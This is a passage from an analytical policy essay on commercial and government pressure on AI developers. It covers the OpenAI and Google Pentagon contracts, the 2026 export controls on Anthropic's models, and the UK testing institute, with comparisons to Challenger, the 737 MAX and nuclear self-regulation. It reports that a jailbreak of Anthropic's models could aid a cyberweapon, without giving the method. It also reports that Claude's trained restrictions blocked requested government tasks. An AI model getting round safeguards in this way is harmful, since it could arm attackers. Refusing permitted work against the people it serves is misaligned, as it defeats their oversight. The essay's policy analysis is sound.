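The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the models from being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that later changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text dates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but it gives no date for "Department policy" in general.

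The first version's surveillance terms ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. That could still have allowed the mass analysis of legally purchased data that Anthropic feared. After widespread criticism, Sam Altman negotiated additions within days (The Intercept, 2026). The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially acquired data.

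The addition closes much of the gap, but it applies only to deliberate surveillance, so it may not cover data about Americans that the Pentagon picks up while watching foreigners. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman later called the original deal "sloppy", according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*.

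OpenAI relies more on technical control than on this wording. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, including classifiers (software that detects forbidden requests), and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is true of a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a model in a data center could control a connected drone.

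The terms of Google's Pentagon AI deal, made public by The Information, allow "any lawful government purpose" but add that the system "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, the last phrase may apply to both uses, which would permit mass surveillance with human oversight. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

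In mid-April, Google was pressing for contract terms that would ban both uses, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), a summary of news reports. The final contract mentions both uses but does not clearly ban either.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Broad classified access |
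| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without oversight | No public wording found |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without oversight | No public wording found |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help adjust them on request | Unknown |
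| Who can spot a breach | OpenAI and the Pentagon | In practice, only the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Supplier's remedy | Can end the contract | No veto over lawful operations | Unknown |

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports xAI's broad access and quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. Using several vendors is sensible purchasing, but it weakens every supplier's bargaining position because the Pentagon can replace a company that insists on stricter terms.

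### Ending the contract as a remedy

When asked what it would do if the government broke the agreement, OpenAI said, "As with any contract, we could terminate it," but added that it did not expect this to happen.

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thinks this remedy is weak. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, she argues that OpenAI can enforce its terms only by walking away, and that Anthropic had assumed it was free to do the same. Given how the government treated Anthropic, OpenAI would have to expect to lose more than one contract if it left over a dispute.

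A supplier also has to discover a breach before it can terminate a contract over it. Google's models run on networks with no outside connection, where it cannot see what users ask or what they do with the answers, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The standard disputes clause in US government contracts usually requires a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so OpenAI's right to leave may depend on wording it has not published. Leaving also does nothing about harm already done, and the Pentagon has several approved suppliers, so it could move the same work to another.

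OpenAI says it doesn't depend on terminating the contract. Its classifiers can block a single forbidden request while the contract continues, and its staff can see problems that Google's cannot. This advantage is probably the most important difference between the two deals.

But OpenAI's safeguards may carry a legal risk that the company did not face when it signed. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from performing government tasks. The Pentagon could see a classifier that blocks a request during an operation in much the same way. OpenAI's safeguards are therefore strongest while the government accepts their use.

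### Google's path back to military work

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Because of their objections, Google let its contract for the program expire. It also published principles in which it pledged not to pursue weapons or surveillance technology. The table shows what happened next, according to The Next Web.

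| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
| February 2025 | Removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for AI leadership |
| December 2025 | Supplied Gemini for GenAI.mil |
| February 2026 | Withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice control for drone swarms |
| March 2026 | Supplied Gemini agents for unclassified work by three million Pentagon personnel |
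| April 2026 | Extended Gemini to classified networks |

Google will now sell the military a general-purpose model but seems unwilling to build a particular weapon. It told the government that it lacked the resources for the drone contest, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that its decision not to take part followed an internal ethics review. The Next Web doubts that the distinction between a model and a weapon means much on a classified network. The distinction does mean that someone else has to engineer the weapon, though Google cannot tell whether they are using Gemini.

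The money from these contracts doesn't explain the change well. Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google, and even a quarter of the $9 billion cloud contract, paid in a single year, would have been under 1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google may have cared more about keeping up with rivals, its standing with the government, or national security. Its executives would probably cite national security, and some of them surely believe that was the reason.

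Project Maven continued after Google left. Palantir, a data analysis company, took it over, and The Next Web puts the value of its Maven work at $13 billion. Google's exit still kept its own technology out of the program for years, although people who favor military contracts can cite Palantir's takeover as proof that refusal achieves nothing.

### Whether employee protests changed the terms

On April 27, 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They argued that Google could not enforce limits on a network it could not see, so the only guarantee was to "reject any classified workloads".

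The letter does not appear to have changed the contract. Tom's Hardware dates Google's amendment to the same Monday, and Google had already been negotiating over surveillance and weapons for weeks.

Employees had also tried to stop the deal privately. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Turner also proposed a framework for military work, which he says nobody evaluated. This is one participant's account, but it fits the public sequence of events.

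A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over current military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). EconoTimes cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to.

Others turned to unions. On November 12, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. The unions say management treated earlier talks as an administrative exercise, while Google DeepMind says it has acted in good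 faith. A recognized union would give staff a formal way to press their objections, but it could not by itself cancel a contract.

Public criticism did change OpenAI's terms. The company added to them on March 2, three days after the deal, while customers were moving to a competitor. Liang notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. It is unclear how much OpenAI's own employees contributed to the change. OpenAI had more to lose from angry consumers than Google did from 580 signatures, and the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and presumably wanted to keep another.

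Google's employees were in a stronger position in 2018. There were about seven times as many signatures, the contract was small, and Google had not yet built a large business with the military.

### The June 2026 restrictions on new models

In February, the Pentagon pressured Anthropic to set fewer limits, while in June other parts of the US government pushed AI companies to be more cautious.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced abilities in cybersecurity. The scheme works roughly as follows:

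1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests.
2. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

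The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a license before exporting or transferring them to anyone, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

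*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of why this happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help make a working cyberweapon. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

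Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

If Sacks is right, commercial pressure kept a dangerous product on sale until a government stepped in, but if Anthropic is right, the government took two products off the market over a minor flaw. Judging between these accounts would require the details of the jailbreak and a comparison with rival models, neither of which is public. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a partner with mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power but also competes with it for users.

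The legal basis was plausible but untested. Export controls can cover a model's weights, but a customer who sends questions to a model never receives the weights. The controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had thought a new law was needed to cover such use. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

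The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

OpenAI also restricted a model, launching GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

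| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export control order | Request |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Who kept access at first | No customers | Selected partners |
| What ended the limits | Commerce lifted its order on June 30 | Press reports of a "green light" on July 8 |

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House denied having approved or disapproved OpenAI's decision. That may be formally true, but the government had just removed a competitor's products from the market, so OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, which often disagree, both concluded that the voluntary scheme was licensing in practice.

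### Favoring and punishing suppliers

A government that buys AI and also controls its release can misuse its position by going easy on a supplier it needs or by using safety rules against one it dislikes.

The evidence that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic is mixed. The company was in court against the Pentagon when the order arrived, and Pete Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" he was right to have thrown the company out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, given this history, it was hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked company. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

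The GPT-5.6 request two weeks later counts against the idea that officials were only after Anthropic, because OpenAI was a supplier in good standing and still had to limit its launch. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) also raised the question of whether officials were singling out Anthropic. The government lifted Anthropic's controls in under three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it mainly wanted to hurt the company. But OpenAI got a polite request and kept some customers, while Anthropic got an order that applied even to its own researchers. Timing explains part of this difference, though perhaps not all of it, since it is easier to restrict a model before anyone depends on it.

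There is less evidence of favoritism, and nobody has shown that US officials overlooked a danger because they needed a supplier. But the incentive exists, and the executive order strengthens it by letting the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decide which models the scheme covers. An intelligence agency may value the ability that makes a model dangerous, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and want to use it before others can. The NSA's reported use of Mythos during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would fit that motive.

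The two roles can also affect each other without anyone abusing them. Suppose a new model would earn a company $1 billion a month, and refusing a contract term raises the chance of a one-month hold on its release from 5% to 15%. Refusing then has an expected cost of $100 million, as much as Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth in a year. The company can feel this pressure even if no official makes a threat, as long as it believes the two decisions might be connected.

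Secrecy makes this belief harder to dispel. The White House finalized the scheme's detailed rules in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the rules covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined, despite an agreement in September, to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

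The large companies had seen the rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this helps the established suppliers. They can prepare for the review, while competitors that haven't seen the rules may learn the standard only by failing to meet it.

It is reasonable to keep the exact cybersecurity tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. These risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long the decision may take or how a company can appeal.

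Even the civilian testers are not clearly independent. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The White House also sets policy on buying AI and, on September 29, published a voluntary safety accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

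There is a case for letting a customer do some of the testing, because the military has classified knowledge of threats that a civilian agency may lack, and it suffers directly if a model it has bought fails. The Center for American Progress, one of the scheme's sharpest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to one president holding this power without published rules or court review. A president could, for example, hold back one company's model while letting through one from a rival in which his family had invested.

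### Britain as buyer and tester

The British government both buys AI models and tests them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, examines new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot order them to delay or withdraw a model.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI in public services. In February 2025 the department announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore such uses. On the same day, it changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute. In July it signed an agreement with OpenAI on possible government uses of OpenAI's models and closer sharing of technical information with the institute. The Ministry of Justice later arranged for about 2,500 of its staff to use ChatGPT.

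One minister therefore oversees both the people who look for faults in a company's models and the people who want that company's help and investment. There is no public evidence that this arrangement has softened a test result. Britain is also less able than the United States to punish a company, because it is a smaller customer and the institute cannot block a release. The institute's weakness is that a company that disliked its findings could ignore them or stop giving it early access.

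## Schedule and customer pressure in aerospace and nuclear power

NASA both bought the space shuttle's rockets and judged whether they were safe to fly. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The inquiries that followed published far more about how managers decided to launch than any AI company has published about a release.

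### Challenger and Morton Thiokol

Two solid rocket boosters supplied 80% of the shuttle's thrust at liftoff. Morton Thiokol built the motors in segments at its plant in Utah, and workers stacked the segments at the launch site in Florida. Each joint between segments had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second of which was a backup. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first O-ring into the gap and close it within a fraction of a second.

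In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close. By 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the contract, accepted that the backup seal might not work once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Cold added to the danger by stiffening the rubber, which then took longer to move into the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

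The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that NASA and Thiokol responded to damaged O-rings by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, restricted further launches because of the damage, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first seal and blackened the grease behind it. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended on the call that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

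NASA's managers disputed the reasoning. Gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was not obvious, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when they asked him to. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

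Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objection.

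Lund later tried to explain to the Rogers Commission why he had changed his mind. Normally Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its motor was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this. Five of the six joints held the next morning, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong.

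Thiokol had been the only supplier of the motors since 1973. NASA had chosen it mainly for its low costs, although evaluators had ranked its proposal last of four on design and development. Analysts put its income from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*.

At the time of the launch, Thiokol was negotiating to sell NASA another 120 to 180 motors, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. On January 21, a week before the accident, NASA announced that it intended to find a second supplier, though the Los Angeles Times dates the announcement to late December. A NASA official told the newspaper that Thiokol's managers were "not pleased".

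Thiokol denied that the negotiations had affected its recommendation. Its spokesman said that a competitor would need at least five years to start taking its business, and that Thiokol would have the contract as long as the shuttle flew. This defense is reasonable, since a fatal accident could end the whole program, and managers who thought one was likely had a strong financial reason to delay. But if they thought the danger was small, an annoyed customer was the more immediate problem.

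The existing contract did little to change this balance. According to GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), Thiokol earned a bonus for motors that worked and kept 60% of any savings below the target cost. It could lose $10 million, about an eighth of its maximum fee of $84.4 million, if a faulty motor destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew.

After the accident, Thiokol settled with NASA by accepting a $10 million cut in its fee, on the condition that NASA did not formally find it responsible. It also agreed to do an estimated $505 million of redesign and recovery work without profit. But the rest of the contract grew, and Thiokol's maximum fee rose to $86 million even after the cut. GAO noted that if the dispute had gone to court, Thiokol might have argued that NASA used "economic duress" to obtain the recommendation to launch.

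The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the case, including more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and concluded that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. She wrote that she contradicted the commission "in both fact and interpretation" (Vaughan).

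*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) argues that the managers accused of breaking NASA's rules had followed them. When a booster came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as a new danger. They studied it, found a local cause, fixed it and classified the risk as acceptable. The next flight was usually fine. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so they accepted a little more each time. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

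Money still matters in her account, but its influence began much earlier. In the 1970s, NASA won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would carry commercial satellites and so largely pay for themselves. Engineers as well as managers came to accept cost and schedule limits as given, and they never halted flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage. Even on the last night, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline so that NASA could decide before expensive launch preparations began at midnight. They rushed their charts, and NASA's managers found errors that weakened the case for waiting.

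Vaughan also reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. The engineers had the data to plot temperature against damage for every launch but had never done so. After the accident, two investigators made that chart and found a clear relationship.

Her account better explains the years of flying with damaged seals, when nobody needed to choose money over safety, while the commission's better explains the half hour in which four managers overruled engineers who had just advised against launching. Lund's testimony suggests that NASA's reaction influenced him, though Mason said the NASA managers' remarks made little difference to his own thinking. The contract talks gave Thiokol a motive to please NASA, but none of the managers whose testimony the commission quotes described taking the talks into account.

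The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Larger penalties might have made Thiokol's managers more cautious if they were knowingly trading safety for a contract, but would have had much less effect if, as Vaughan argues, the people involved did not believe they were doing anything wrong.

AI companies can reverse the burden of proof in much the same way. For example, staff who doubted OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update had only an impression to counter good test results. But NASA was the only customer for Thiokol's shuttle motors, whereas Anthropic had many other customers when it refused the Pentagon.

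### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to win back airlines that were interested in the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient plane from its rival Airbus. One of the MAX's main attractions was its similarity to the older 737s that many airlines already flew. If pilots could learn the differences from a short computer course, airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists this lighter training, known as Level B, as a design objective of the MAX.

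Boeing also attached a financial penalty to the promise in its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. According to the House report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing would have to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. CBS News puts the possible cost at up to $400 million for the Southwest contract alone.

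The training target became dangerous because of flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, so one faulty sensor could make it keep forcing the nose down.

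Boeing avoided presenting MCAS to the FAA as a new function because that would invite closer scrutiny and perhaps a demand for simulator training. In 2016 the company made MCAS more powerful. Within hours of getting approval for the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. An engineer who saw a pilot struggling in a simulator that year asked about repeated MCAS activations, and another employee questioned the reliance on one sensor. The House investigators found that Boeing dismissed such questions or did not investigate them thoroughly.

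JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the dates of the certification and the crashes, and Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports that Boeing later changed its position on training.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2011 | Boeing agrees to the price penalty with Southwest |
| 2016 | Boeing strengthens MCAS and removes it from the crew manual |
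| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737 MAX |
| October 2018 | A Lion Air flight crashes 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people |
| March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashes 6 minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people |
| January 2020 | Boeing supports simulator training for MAX pilots |

Boeing's promise turned out to be a bad bargain even in financial terms. In January 2020 the company estimated that the worldwide grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. At that cost, paying Southwest $400 million would have been worthwhile if simulator training and the scrutiny that came with it had cut the chance of a grounding by just over two percentage points. Boeing would also have lost some sales to Airbus, so the break-even point was higher. There is no public evidence that anyone at Boeing made this calculation.

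The contract shows what Boeing stood to lose, but not how much the Southwest penalty influenced each decision about MCAS. Boeing was selling the same convenience to other airlines, so it might have resisted simulator training even without the penalty. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The report's account of the contract and the manual describes specific documents, so it depends less on the staff's political views than the broader criticism of Boeing's management does.

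The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, selected Boeing employees check on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a plane meet federal rules. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do the work itself. But Boeing pays them and wants the plane approved on time, which critics call a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America.

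AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that a House committee found delegation had left the FAA unaware of some of the MAX's features. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that the committee also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Hiring more government inspectors would help with the first problem but not the second, because in those cases the FAA's experts had done their job.

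Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, accepted that the system could be improved but denied that it was broken. The long-term record partly supported him. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the two decades before 2018. Delegation was common throughout that period, so it is compatible with very safe flying. The figures do not show that delegation caused the improvement, or that it works well when a manufacturer plays down the importance of a new system.

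Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain decisions on critical features.

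The act has had mixed results. It set a deadline of December 2022 for new planes to have modern cockpit warning systems, but two later versions of the MAX were going to miss it. Boeing's chief executive suggested that the company might cancel one of them, and Congress waived the deadline in return for other safety improvements. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had made its FAA-approved employees more independent, but warned that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

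A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door opening had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had left out the bolts that held the panel in place, and it blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing. The accident shows that better checks on a design cannot protect passengers from hurried or careless production. It does not prove that the 2020 act failed, because the act mainly concerned design and this was a factory error.

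The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 planes a month, which limited how much Boeing could gain by hurrying. It eased the cap in October 2025, after letting Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual planes.

AI companies also have a reason to describe a new product as a minor variation on an old one. Google at first defended its new Deep Think mode by citing tests of an older model, much as Boeing relied on the MAX's similarity to earlier 737s. Unlike Boeing's employees, who checked the plane against government rules, AI companies mostly check their models against rules they wrote themselves.

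### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged public trust in every American nuclear plant, including well-run ones. Later that year, the plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. A presidential panel had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), but no law required it.

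INPO's inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years. Some 13,000 experts had taken part by the time INPO's president, Jim Ellis, described the system in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. An experienced operator can recognize a badly run control room even when it meets every written rule. The visitors also take good ideas back to their own plants, which benefits the companies that lend them.

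INPO's inspectors grade each plant and deliver their criticism to its chief executive in person. Chief executives also meet as a group, where a poor grade is embarrassing in front of peers whose respect they want. This puts pressure on the person who controls the budget. A plant's safety manager may know for years that a pump needs replacing, but the chief executive can pay for it. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which helps staff speak frankly to inspectors but leaves the public unable to judge the results.

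Insurance gives nuclear plant owners a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit. If an accident exceeded that coverage by $1 billion and 100 reactors shared the bill equally, each reactor's owner would pay $10 million.

Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of federal nuclear inspectors, argues that this shared liability drove the industry to create INPO. He adds that membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's grades can also affect a plant's insurance premiums. Some proposals for insuring AI companies borrow from this arrangement.

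In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American plants also became far more reliable, running at around 90% of capacity in recent years, compared with less than 60% in 1980. INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, was not the only cause of these improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and power companies learned from experience.

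Several things helped INPO avoid the usual weakness of self-regulation, which is that members are lenient with one another. Each company could lose money, and perhaps its license to operate, because of another's accident. Safety also helped revenue more than it did at Boeing or Thiokol, since a well-maintained plant has fewer unexpected shutdowns and sells more electricity. INPO had no other job, such as lobbying, that might compete with safety. The oil industry, by contrast, put its safety body inside its main lobbying group after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

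INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the directors of the plant's operating company a severe report on the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure forced them out, but only after a government order had stopped the plant from earning money. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would have to work alongside strong federal regulation (Claims Journal).

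Commercial pressure could cause a near disaster even with both INPO and a regulator in place. In late 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it postpone for several weeks a shutdown for inspection. When workers examined the reactor in early 2002, they found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been developing for years, and INPO's inspections had not caught it.

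A disaster caused by one AI company's model could bring strict regulation and public hostility for all of them, so AI companies share one another's risks to some extent. But they also compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would see the work they most want to keep secret. Most American power companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company could send an engineer to show a neighboring company how to run a safer plant without losing customers to it.

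## Conflicts of interest in the press, credit ratings and auditing

American nuclear plants could not choose a more lenient inspector than INPO, but many other companies can put pressure on the people who judge them. A carmaker can stop advertising in a critical newspaper, a company selling bonds can choose a more generous rating agency, and a factory can hire a different auditor next year. Researchers have measured the effects of this pressure in all three cases, often more precisely than anyone has measured commercial pressure on AI companies.

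### Advertisers and news coverage

Okie's *Tobacco Ads Snuff Out Anti-smoking Articles* describes three American magazines that cut or rejected material on smoking in the mid-1980s. *Ladies' Home Journal* removed every reference to smoking from a commissioned article on women's health. *The New Republic* dropped a commissioned article on how cigarette advertising affected the press, and the editor of *The Atlantic* rejected a similar proposal from one of his main writers. All the editors denied that advertising was the reason. Editors reject articles for many reasons, so individual cases like these prove little.

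Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992), in *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, studied 99 US magazines over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. They compared magazines that carried cigarette ads with those that did not, adjusting statistically for other differences between them. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the dangers of smoking, compared with 8.3% for a magazine with them. The gap was wider among women's magazines.

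The main weakness is that magazines chose whether to accept cigarette ads. An editor worried about smoking might have refused the ads and published the articles. The gap would then exist even if advertisers had no influence.

Car recalls allow a cleaner comparison. Owners want to know about safety defects, while manufacturers would prefer less publicity. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen compared carmakers' advertising in US newspapers with the papers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised in them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was especially strong for severe recalls.

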